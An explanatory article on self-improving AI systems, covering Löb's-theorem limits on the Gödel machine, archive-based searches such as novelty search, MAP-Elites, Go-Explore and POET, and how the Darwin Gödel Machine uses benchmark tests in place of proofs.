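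Replacing proofs with probabilities weakens the obstacle, since an agent can give high probability to its successor being right without proving it. But Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not block probabilistic reasoners, but note that he did not show that such agents preserve their properties through self-modification. They sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility. An agent that uses these results gives up the certainty of a proof, which was the Gödel machine's main attraction.

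### Does the obstacle apply to the Gödel machine?

Schmidhuber's target theorem compares two amounts of expected reward. Although the truth of a successor's proofs is not part of that comparison, the obstacle still applies, because both amounts depend on what the machine will do later, including the rewrites that later proofs will trigger.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle does apply. They define a Gödel machine as an agent whose fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. They point out that such a machine cannot prove its own theory consistent, which makes it hard to justify turning itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory. It also has trouble assessing the value of leaving its code unchanged. If the theory were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could later prove anything, and might by luck adopt the best possible policy. Since the machine cannot rule this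 out, they conclude, it cannot prove that any action is strictly better than remaining as it is.

This conclusion seems too general. In Schmidhuber's example, a machine should abandon a long set-up phase and press a lever. Suppose each press takes one cycle and earns 1 unit of reward, and the axioms imply that no cycle can earn more. The machine has a million cycles left and needs 100 of them to install the lever-pressing program, so switching earns 999,900 units. If the old program would earn nothing in the next 101 cycles, it could earn at most 999,899 units after that. The machine can prove that the old program would earn nothing in those cycles by tracing its own code through them, which requires the hardware axioms but no trust in future proofs. It can therefore prove that switching is strictly better.

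It is harder to prove that a faster proof searcher is an improvement. Finding the same rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good. If the theory were inconsistent, the searcher might eventually approve a disastrous rewrite, and a faster searcher would reach it earlier. To prove that speed does no harm, the machine needs either some assurance about proofs it has not yet found or an argument that covers both good and bad rewrites. Schmidhuber expects such a proof to be easy but does not give one.

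The obstacle from Löb's theorem therefore applies when a rewrite's value depends on future proofs, and these rewrites matter most for repeated self-improvement. Schmidhuber is right that proving the target theorem would cover all later self-modifications, but Löb's theorem makes such proofs harder to obtain.

The Global Optimality Theorem does not help the machine here because it assumes that the axioms are consistent. A person reasoning outside the system can assume this, but the machine cannot prove it from those axioms. Its designers could add their consistency as a further axiom, but the enlarged system could not prove its own consistency either.

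It is hard to say how much the problem of self-trust would matter in a real system. In a 2015 announcement, MIRI said that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but that proof-based agents were the best formal model then available of reasoning about a smarter successor. No implementation has come close enough to working to be stopped by this problem.

### The missing premises

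The proof becomes difficult much earlier for the coding agent's new editing tool. To prove that the tool raises expected reward, the machine would need to establish how the language model will use it and what tasks will come up.

In principle, the model's behaviour follows from the axioms, because its weights are a fixed list of numbers and the hardware axioms specify what the processor does with them. But nobody knows a general way to derive the model's answer to a given prompt that is much shorter than doing the arithmetic of running the model. Suppose the machine proves in this way that the agent solves 20 of 60 test tasks with the tool and 18 without it. The proof takes about as much computation as running the test, and the machine still has no theorem about other tasks.

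Knowledge of future tasks has to come from the environment axioms. Schmidhuber answers doubts about proof in an uncertain world by adding the standard axioms of probability and noting that researchers have proved many results about learning in random environments. These axioms describe how to combine probabilities, but they don't supply the probabilities of particular events. Proofs about learning methods usually start from a further assumption, for instance that the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Someone has to justify that assumption for the programming issues the agent will meet next year.

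Schmidhuber suggests a range of environment axioms, and each choice has a drawback. If the designers allowed every computable environment, the machine could not prove that a string-replacement tool helps in all of them. In some, almost all the files in future projects would have repeated lines, and the tool would keep changing the wrong place.

The designers could instead adopt a specific prior, such as Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. This makes the expected reward well defined, but no one knows how to use the prior to prove that the tool will help with real programming issues. Alternatively, they could assume that future tasks resemble the test tasks. This assumption is useful but may be false, and a proof based on it is no more reliable than the assumption.

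*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives a small mathematical example of how much the right premise can achieve. A learner asks a teacher about an unknown rule that labels every whole number 0 or 1. The learner knows in advance that the rule adds up some fixed selection of the number's last three binary digits and gives 0 if the sum is even and 1 if it is odd. The labels of 1, 2 and 4 are then enough to determine the label of every number, whereas no finite set of answers would be enough without the premise.

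Even with the premise, some tests are uninformative. Suppose the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6 and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers: adding the last two binary digits modulo 2, and taking only the third binary digit from the end. The rules give different answers for the number 1.

In Lu's experiments, learners that received a suitable list of questions always reached certainty. Learners that had to wait for informative examples to appear reached it in only 4.83% of trials when 99% of the examples came from a restricted set.

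Lu also proves that no general procedure can extract premises of this kind from arbitrary programs. The proof uses the halting problem, which is that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. The result holds even for two candidate programs. People can still supply the premise in particular cases, as with the three binary digits. A machine therefore cannot count on obtaining the premises for its proofs by analysing code, although the result does not limit how much a system can improve in practice.

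### Are such proofs "impossible in practice"?

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, write that without restrictive assumptions about the system, proving most changes to be net beneficial is "impossible in practice". They offer this as a practical judgement, not a theorem, and give the example of a coding agent that gains new tools.

A new prompt, tool or way of organising memory changes what the language model reads, and nobody has axioms from which to prove that such a change will lead to future success. A machine that kept only provably useful changes would therefore reject nearly everything the Darwin Gödel Machine tries, including the changes that work.

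The claim would be too strong if it covered all self-modifications, but the word "most" leaves room for exceptions. One possible exception is a faster file-search routine that provably returns the same text as the old one. The language model would then receive identical input, so the proof would not depend on how the model responds to anything new. It would still depend on the assumption that saving time does no harm, which is plausible for a coding agent that does not approve its own successors by proof.

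The judgement holds mainly because proving that the editing tool helps requires premises about future tasks, which someone has to supply. Without them, even an AI system that could instantly find every existing proof could not show that the tool helps, so the computation needed to find proofs is not the main reason. Gödel's and Löb's theorems are not the main reason either, because the proof fails before it reaches any question of unprovable truths or trust in a successor.

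## How does searching with an archive differ from improving a single lineage?

A hill-climbing agent would discard the logging edit described earlier, because the edit left the score unchanged. Other useful changes lower the score at first. If every route to a much better agent runs through agents that score worse, a system that keeps only improvements will not reach it.

Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions, call such problems deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull their fingers out. To get free, they first have to push their fingers further in. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable search algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in a reasonable time.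 They attribute the failure to the score rather than the algorithm, because following the score leads the search away from the goal.

### A three-version example

Suppose a coding agent can take three forms. Version A, the starting point, scores 20. Version B has a new editing tool that its prompts do not yet explain, and scores 15. Version C has the tool and prompts that explain it, and scores 50. An attempt to modify A produces B with probability 0.2, and an attempt to modify B produces C with probability 0.2. All other attempts produce nothing usable, so the search can reach C only through B.

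Strict hill climbing never reaches C. It produces B about once in five attempts and rejects it each time, because 15 is less than 20.

Now suppose the system stores both versions and picks each parent at random with equal probability. An event with probability p per attempt takes 1/p attempts on average, so B appears after about 5 attempts. From then on, the system picks B half the time and turns it into C in a fifth of those cases. The chance of producing C is therefore 0.1 per attempt, so C takes about 10 more attempts, or 15 in total.

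The search takes more attempts as the archive grows. If the archive holds 50 versions and only B leads to C, the chance per attempt falls to 1/50 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the second step takes about 250 attempts. For a self-modifying agent, each attempt includes a benchmark run.

Picking parents in proportion to their scores avoids most of the wasted attempts if the other 48 versions score poorly, but wastes more attempts if they all score slightly higher than B.

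| Archive | Choice of parent | Chance of C per attempt | Average attempts from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Uniform | 0.1 | 10 |
| A, B and 48 others | Uniform | 0.004 | 250 |
| A, B and 48 others that score 1 | In proportion to score | 0.036 | 28 |
| A, B and 48 others that score 20 | In proportion to score | 0.003 | 332 |

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley removed the score from the search, which goes further than storing low-scoring candidates. Their method, novelty search, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. They tested it on simulated robots that had to navigate a maze.

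A small neural network steered each robot, using six sensors for the distance to nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with very simple networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, produced the networks. The mazes had dead ends that came close to the goal. In the harder maze, a robot had to move through areas much further from the goal before reaching it.

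Lehman and Stanley ran NEAT with three different rules for selecting parents. One favoured robots that finished close to the goal. Another selected at random. The third favoured novelty, which they defined as

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k robots whose behaviour is most similar to that of robot x, and dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. A robot therefore scores well if it ends up where few others have. The comparison covers the current population and an archive of robots that were highly novel when they appeared. The goal played no part in selection, and the program checked for it only to know when to stop.

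| Rule for selecting parents | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal did no better than selecting at random. Even in the easier maze, it needed about 56,000 robots on average to find a solution, while novelty search needed about 18,000. The algorithm and its settings were otherwise the same, so the difference comes from the selection rule.

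The archive in novelty search has a narrower purpose than the one in the three-version example. It mainly records where the search has been, so that the population does not keep returning to the same places. It doesn't have to grow indefinitely. When Lehman and Stanley limited it to the 250 most recent entries, novelty search solved the harder maze in all 40 runs.

They also tried a simulated two-legged robot, which had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Across 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. Many of the runs that selected for distance settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, which gained some distance but could not develop into walking.

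### The evidence from Picbreeder

Novelty search grew out of an accident on Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where visitors bred images. A small neural network generated each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position. The site showed a visitor 15 images, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and the site mutated the parents' networks to make the next 15. Visitors could publish their images, and others could continue from any published image, so the published images worked as an archive.

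Kenneth Stanley, one of Picbreeder's creators, was breeding from an image of an alien face when he noticed that its eyes had moved down and looked like wheels. He soon had a picture of a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this gave him the idea for novelty search.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the same algorithm could find Picbreeder images when each was set as a target. They chose six images that visitors had already bred and replaced the visitors with a program that selected for resemblance to the target. Each run had a population of 150 instead of 15 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

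| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

The ancestors of the Skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these images because they liked them, but a program selecting for resemblance to a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of resemblance would not help, because it would penalise these ancestors even more.

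The experiment shows that selecting for resemblance is a poor way to find the Skull, but it doesn't show that an aimless search would find it again. Picbreeder's visitors produced thousands of images, and the Skull became a target only because it had turned up among them. Woolley and Stanley report that people who came to the site wanting a particular image were often frustrated.

The failure also depends on the search method. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the finished Skull by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust each weight to reduce the error. The result was practically identical to the original. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) notes that gradient descent works well for Picbreeder images when the network's structure is fixed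 in advance. A system that rewrites its own code has neither such a gradient to follow nor a finished example of the agent it is looking for, so the evolutionary runs are the closer comparison.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search has no reason to refine a good solution once it has found one. Quality-diversity search looks for many solutions that differ in kind, each as good as possible of its kind. The best-known algorithm of this type is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. It works as follows:

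1. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few descriptors, such as its height and weight.
2. The user divides the range of each descriptor into intervals. Together, the intervals form a grid of cells, one of which might hold tall, light robots.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions, places each in the cell that matches its descriptors, and keeps only the best in each cell.
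4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a mutated copy of the solution there.
5. It measures the copy's performance and descriptors. The copy enters the matching cell if that cell is empty or its occupant performs worse. Otherwise, the algorithm discards the copy.
6. It repeats steps 4 and 5 until it runs out of time or computation.

Each cell therefore has its own incumbent, and a challenger must outperform it to replace it, as in hill climbing. But the challenger can descend from the occupant of any cell. For example, a mutated copy of a tall robot may turn out to be short and replace the best short robot found so far.

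For a coding agent, the descriptors might be the number of tools it has and the average amount of text it generates per task. With 5 intervals for one and 10 for the other, the archive could hold at most 50 versions. Version B in the earlier example would survive if its extra tool put it in a different cell from A. If both fell into the same cell, MAP-Elites would discard B just as hill climbing does. The choice of descriptors determines which stepping stones the archive can keep.

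Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on neural networks that had to recognise whether both halves of an eight-pixel image contained an object. The descriptors were a network's connection cost and how modular it was. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found a better-performing best network than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune presented these results as preliminary.

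Mouret and Clune also traced the ancestry of the successful networks. Most had a parent in the same region of the grid, but the full lineages of four networks often passed through many distant regions. A separate search within each region would have missed those routes.

### Storing places to explore from

An archive can also store situations instead of designs. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) used one to explore video games in which rewards are rare. Their algorithm, Go-Explore, addresses two weaknesses they saw in earlier learning methods. They call these detachment, in which a learner loses track of a promising place it has visited, and derailment, in which the random actions it tries on the way back keep it from getting there.

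Go-Explore keeps an archive of the game states it has reached and the actions that led to each. It groups similar states into cells by shrinking the screen image until small differences disappear. In each round it picks a stored state, returns to it by reloading the simulator, and takes random actions from there. Any state in a new cell enters the archive, and a better route to a known cell replaces the old one. MAP-Elites usually modifies a solution and runs it again from the start, whereas Go-Explore continues from where a stored route ended.

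The resulting routes work only if the game behaves exactly as before, so a second stage trains a neural network to play well under random disturbances. On Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult game of this kind, the trained networks averaged 43,791 points. The previous best under the same rules was 11,618, and the human average was 4,753.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested returning to stored states more directly with a simulated robot arm. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and received a reward only when it succeeded. Go-Explore quickly found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves. They compared it with a learner that received a bonus for visiting rare cells but had to find its own way back to them. That learner never put the object on any shelf, even with 50 times as much experience. Both methods used the same cells, so the descriptors cannot explain the difference.

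A self-modifying program can return to an earlier version of itself as easily as a simulated game can to an earlier state, because it can reload the earlier code exactly.

### Storing tasks as well as solutions

The maze and the video games stayed the same throughout each search. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, let the search invent its own tasks too. POET stores pairs, each consisting of an obstacle course and a neural network that controls a two-legged walker on it. It begins with flat ground and repeats three operations:

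- It makes new courses by changing the gaps, stumps, stairs or roughness of existing ones. Only a course whose walker scores at least 200 can be a parent. POET adds a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard, which means that the walker it inherits scores between 50 and 300.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It regularly tries each walker on the other courses and replaces the local one if a newcomer does better.

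The last operation, called transfer, can help a walker escape a local optimum. In one run, a walker on flat ground moved in a crouch. POET created a second course with small stumps and copied the walker there, where it kept stumbling but eventually learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred this walker back to the flat course, replacing the crouching one. After further training there, it scored 349, whereas the crouching gait reached 309 with the same amount of computation.

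Wang and colleagues compared POET with training directly on some of the courses it had solved, where success required a score of 230. On three courses, the best of five direct attempts scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Many walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling. Training on a sequence of gradually harder courses leading up to the target often worked when the target was easier, but it fell well short on the hardest targets, even with as much training as POET had used.

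These comparisons favour POET somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the targets from among its successes. They note that POET cannot guarantee a solution to a course chosen in advance. A further experiment avoids this problem by comparing POET with a version that has transfer switched off. Only the full version solved any courses in the hardest category.

### What makes a search open-ended?

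The user of MAP-Elites decides in advance which differences between solutions count. Once the algorithm has filled every cell it can reach, it can improve the solutions in those cells but cannot discover a new kind of solution. An open-ended search is meant to keep finding new kinds.

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as designs, programs or game strategies. The system is open-ended for that observer if the artifacts are novel, meaning that later ones keep surprising an observer who knows the earlier ones, and learnable, meaning that seeing more of the series makes later ones easier to predict.

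Neither condition implies the other. A machine that prints random digits remains unpredictable, but studying the earlier digits does not help anyone predict the next. A machine that counts upwards is easy to learn but soon stops being surprising.

Whether a system counts as open-ended under this definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its play becomes novel to an average player sooner than to an expert. Later, the average player can no longer work out what to learn from it, so for that player the system stops being open-ended. They argue that the definition is still objective once an observer is chosen, because researchers can then measure how predictable the artifacts are. They say it is an open question whether all reasonable observers would agree about the same system.

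POET comes closer to open-endedness than MAP-Elites, since its tasks change along with its solutions. But only a few numbers describe each obstacle course, and each number has a maximum, so the supply of surprising courses is limited. The follow-up paper *Enhanced POET* (2020) says the original had trouble balancing creativity and optimisation.

Chen, Wang and Qu's definition of open-ended self-improvement is stricter than Hughes and colleagues' definition in that it requires the criteria for improvement to change. A system of coding agents with a fixed benchmark could be open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, provided the observer kept learning something new from the agents.

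### Language models as judges of novelty

The kind of novelty people care about is hard to write as a formula. Lehman and Stanley noted that their maze search could continue indefinitely after solving the maze, producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Each robot would count as new under the formula, but nobody would find it interesting.

OMNI, short for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", uses a language model to judge what is interesting. The model can stand in for a person's opinion because it has learned from a great deal of human writing. Zhang and colleagues describe the underlying idea as taking something from an archive, modifying it, and keeping the result if it is interestingly new. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites OMNI and its successor, OMNI-EPIC, as work on matching the human sense of what is interesting.

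Such a judge could keep version B from the earlier example because it can edit part of a file, which no previous agent could do, and reject a version that only rewords a prompt. The designers would have to trust the model's judgment of which differences matter, but they would not have to list those differences in advance.

Earle and colleagues tested that taste by rebuilding Picbreeder and replacing its visitors with language models that can see images. In each run, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 2,000 sessions. In each session, it chose an image to continue from or started afresh, selected parents for 20 generations, and published the result. They then measured how well the images matched 1,824 common objects, how varied they looked, and how varied their captions were, with higher numbers being better.

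| Who made the choices | Match to common objects | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's visitors | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

The model's images were more recognisable than those from random choices, but hardly more varied. It often published dozens of near-copies and kept returning to the same few images in the archive. An archive offers little protection against a local optimum if most of its entries go unused.

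Giving the model a different personality prompt in each session, drawn from a set of 1,000, increased the variety. When variety was measured from captions, the model scored slightly higher than people did. However, 10% to 20% of the archives from these sessions consisted of noisy, meaningless patterns, which Earle and colleagues compare to images designed to fool a neural network. A language model also wrote the captions, so part of the measured variety probably reflects captioning errors.

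The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro in this set-up because it focused more on perfecting particular images. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily better at judging what is interesting, though Earle and colleagues did not test later models.

### When novelty is too easy

A search for novelty can become unproductive when there are endless ways to be different that do not matter. Lehman and Stanley showed this by removing two outer walls from their harder maze, which let the robots drive out into empty space where every stopping point counted as new. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal did no better, solving it in 2.

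Mouret and Clune likewise say that novelty search does not work well when the space of possible behaviours is very large. It can still work with a long description of behaviour, though. When Lehman and Stanley recorded each robot's position 200 times per run instead of once, which gave 400 numbers to compare, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze reliably. They suggest that it did so because NEAT tries simple networks before complicated ones, and simple networks rarely produce chaotic movements.

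The greater danger is counting trivial changes as novel. A program can rename its variables or reword its prompts indefinitely, and if each change counted as new, the archive would fill with versions that all behave alike.

Designers can prevent this by choosing better descriptors, but then some of the credit belongs to them. Lehman and Stanley's descriptor, a robot's final position, suits a task of reaching a place. When they instead treated any two robots that finished equally far from the goal as alike, even in different parts of the maze, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Conversely, Ecoffet and colleagues raised Go-Explore's average score on Montezuma's Revenge from 43,791 points to more than 1.7 million by defining its cells by the character's room, position, level and keys.

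### Escaping without an archive

A search that keeps only one version can also get past a local optimum. Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a change that lowers the score. In the three-version example, a single lineage that accepts B half the time needs about 10 attempts to move from A to B and 5 more to reach C, for a total of 15, the same as the two-member archive. If it always accepts B, it needs only 10 attempts in total, 5 fewer than the archive.

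This works because the example has no dead ends. Suppose instead that every failed attempt yields a broken version that also scores 15. A lineage that accepts every new version then gets from A to C only if both steps succeed, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Even if each dead end is detected immediately and the lineage restarts from A, it needs 25 runs from A on average, or about 30 attempts in total. An archive would still need about 15 attempts if broken versions could be recognised and discarded, because the search can return to B after a failure. If they couldn't be recognised, they would fill the archive and slow the search, as in the case with 50 members.

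Restarts alone do not help a strict hill climber that always begins at A, because it would reject B every time. They help if some of them begin at a version from which the score can rise steadily to the goal. Designers of coding agents could get such starts by writing several different initial agents.

Lehman and Stanley reply that methods like simulated annealing still follow the original score and can fail if local optima are everywhere. Their maze results give this some support. NEAT already protects unusual networks from direct competition with the rest of the population, but it solved the harder maze only three times when selecting for closeness to the goal.

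*Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) offers a stronger challenge because it changes how the search uses the score. It splits the total reward into parts, such as the reward that a robot collects in each quarter of a maze. Lexicase selection then picks parents by going through the parts in random order and keeping only the best candidates on each. A robot that does well in one unusual area can become a parent even if its total is low. With 16 or 64 parts, this method outperformed MAP-Elites in a maze task, even though it has no explicit mechanism for preserving diversity. People still had to divide up the maze, much as they have to choose the cells for MAP-Elites.

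## How does the Darwin Gödel Machine replace proofs with tests?

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies archive search to coding agents that rewrite their own code, and uses benchmark tests where a Gödel machine would need a proof. By 2025, researchers had tried most of the system's parts separately.

### The systems it builds on

Evolving programs through random edits works poorly because most random edits break the program. In *Evolution through Large Models*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) replaced the random edits with a language model trained on changes that programmers had made on GitHub. The model receives a file and a short message describing a change, and writes the change. To compare it with random mutation, they put up to five bugs into a small function and measured how often a single edit fixed them all. With five bugs, random mutation failed in all 100,000 trials because one edit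 had to fix all five at once, but the language model managed it. Combined with MAP-Elites, the method started from one mediocre handwritten program and produced hundreds of thousands of working programs, each of which built a simulated walking robot.

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used a language model to improve a program that itself improves code. Their first "improver" was a short program that asked the model for several better versions of some code and returned the one with the highest utility. They then gave the improver its own code to improve, and scored each new improver by how well it solved other tasks. Average scores on a test problem rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. One improver developed with GPT-4 beat the original on five problems it had not trained on, and raised the score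 on random 3-SAT problems from 21.2% to 75.1%.

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) introduced an archive of earlier agents and their scores. A meta agent, the part of the system that writes modifications rather than solving tasks, reads this archive and then programs a new agent. On a set of visual puzzles, the best agent combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12 that had not produced high scores when they first appeared. The meta agent itself never changes, so better agents do not make it better at designing the next one.

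In *Gödel Agent*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed this division. Their agent rewrites its own code while running, including the code that decides what to rewrite. It relies on feedback from its tasks instead of proofs. Using GPT-3.5, it scored 64.2% on a set of maths problems, compared with 53.4% for Hu and colleagues' method, but the two were almost level on difficult science questions (34.9% and 34.6%). Zhang and colleagues object that such tasks do not always require the skills needed for self-modification, since an agent can get better at maths without getting better at editing code.

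The closest relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this problem by using programming tasks. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, stored every version of their agent but always had the best one so far write the next. Half of an agent's utility came from its benchmark scores, a quarter from low cost and a quarter from speed. The 15 rounds cost about $7,000. The score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 47% by round 9, fell to 27% in round 13 and reached 53% in round 14. The drop did little harm because the next round could go back to a better version. This makes the method safer than a strict single lineage, but it never builds on a version that scores below the best.

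### One round of the search

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive initially contains one agent, the simple one with a shell and a whole-file editor. Each round then has five steps:

1. **Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with odds that depend on its score and on how many working children it already has.
2. **Diagnosis.** OpenAI's o1 model reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a GitHub issue.
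3. **Self-edit.** The parent receives this issue and edits its own codebase to resolve it. The edited codebase is the child.
4. **Testing.** The child attempts a small set of benchmark tasks, and more if it does well.
5. **Admission.** The child enters the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The second step gives self-modification the same form as a SWE-bench task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that better coding agents are also better at modifying themselves.

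However, the agent only carries out the change. The model o1, which stays the same throughout the search, chooses what to change by following a prompt that people wrote. The prompt includes engineering advice, such as making new tools work in any repository and avoiding potentially infinite loops. An agent can therefore become better at implementing improvements but not at choosing them. Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to letting the agent do its own diagnosis, and say they used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available.

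The tests come in stages because they are expensive. Running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350.

| SWE-bench tasks attempted in total | Which agents get this far |
|---|---|
| 10 | Every new agent |
| 60 | Agents that can still edit code |
| 200 | Agents that solve more than 40% of the 60 tasks and rank in the archive's top two |

The Polyglot runs had only two stages. An agent that solved more than 40% of 10 exercises went on to a set of 50.

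The 200 sampled SWE-bench tasks come from only three of the full benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them concern the web framework Django. An agent could therefore raise its score by becoming better at Django in particular.

### How the score affects the choice of parent

The system gives each agent in the archive a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of test tasks the agent has solved, and n is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the total weight of all agents in the archive. Agents with a perfect score are not eligible.

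The first factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The number 10 sets its steepness, and 0.5 places its midpoint at a score of 50%. The second factor favours agents with few working children. It falls to a half after one working child and to a fifth after four.

| Agent | Factor for score | Factor for children | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 50%, 4 working children | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
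| Scores 50%, 10 working children | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Scores 20%, no children | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 |
| Scores 0%, no children | 0.007 | 1 | 0.007 |

If the archive holds only the first and third of these agents, the system picks the weaker one with probability 0.047 / (0.10 + 0.047), or about a third of the time. Once the stronger agent has 10 working children, the weaker one is slightly more likely to be picked than the stronger one. Even an agent that solves nothing has a small chance of being picked.

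The rule works well in the earlier three-version example, where A scores 20, B scores 15 and only B can lead to C, which scores 50. Once A has produced B, A's weight is 0.024 and B's is 0.029. The system then picks B about 55% of the time, although B scores lower.

Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a "novelty bonus", but it only counts an agent's children, whereas novelty search and MAP-Elites measure how different an agent is. A child that differs from its parent only in a reworded prompt receives the full bonus, so trivial variants can take up trials. Any variety in the archive must come from the failures given to o1 and the improvements it generates.

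Counting only working children has another weakness. If all of a parent's children are broken, the parent's weight never falls, and the search can keep returning to it. This could matter in practice, since only 41 of the 80 agents generated in the SWE-bench run could still edit code.

### What 80 rounds produced

On 200 SWE-bench tasks, the best agent solved 50.0%, up from 20.0% for the initial agent. The agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet both to edit themselves and to solve tasks. OpenHands, the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. The search roughly matched that result after starting from a much simpler agent.

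On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents and OpenAI's smaller o3-mini solved the exercises. The score on a 50-exercise subset rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then tested the initial and best agents on all 225 exercises, where the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%.

The best agent probably did worse on the full set because the search had picked it for its score on the subset. The top score among dozens of agents usually reflects luck as well as ability. The initial agent's score hardly changed because the search hadn't picked it for a high score.

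Most of the improvement was real, however. The best agent solved 19 of the 50 exercises in the subset and 69 of the full 225. If it solved the same 19 both times, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 29%. The same calculation gives 14% for the initial agent. The search therefore roughly doubled the score on exercises it had mostly not used. Zhang and colleagues do not report a similar check on the 300 SWE-bench tasks outside their sample.

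The winning SWE-bench agent had gained the following features along its line of descent:

- It checks that its fix is not empty and changes more than test files, and tries again if the check fails.
- It has the finer-grained editing tool described earlier. The tool refuses to replace text that appears more than once, so it cannot silently change the wrong place.
- It summarises the earlier conversation when the conversation becomes too long for the model.
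- It writes up to three fixes, runs the project's existing tests on each, and picks the best.
- It shows the model its previous attempts and their test results before the next attempt, and asks a model to choose between fixes only if their test scores are tied.

The text-replacement feature first appeared in agent 24, and many later agents descended from that agent. The winning Polyglot agent also makes several attempts at each exercise and learns from the results of tests it can run itself rather than the hidden ones.

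These are sensible engineering features, but some improve the score by using more computation. An agent that writes three fixes and picks one makes many more calls to the model than the initial agent, which wrote only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their higher-scoring agents generally cost more to run, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

In the winning SWE-bench lineage, the agents at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but in both cases later descendants outperformed every earlier agent in the line. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia. Its announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents such weaker ancestors as evidence for open-ended search, because simple hill climbing might have discarded them.

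The agents at the dips may really have been worse than their parents, which would make them stepping stones of the kind the archive is meant to preserve. Or they may have been just as good but scored badly by chance, since the underlying models give different answers from run to run. Keeping them was useful either way, but if the low scores were due to chance, a hill climber that repeated its tests might have kept them too. Repeated tests of the parents and children would help settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues do not report any.

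### Which parts of the system mattered?

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system, a kind of experiment that researchers call an ablation.

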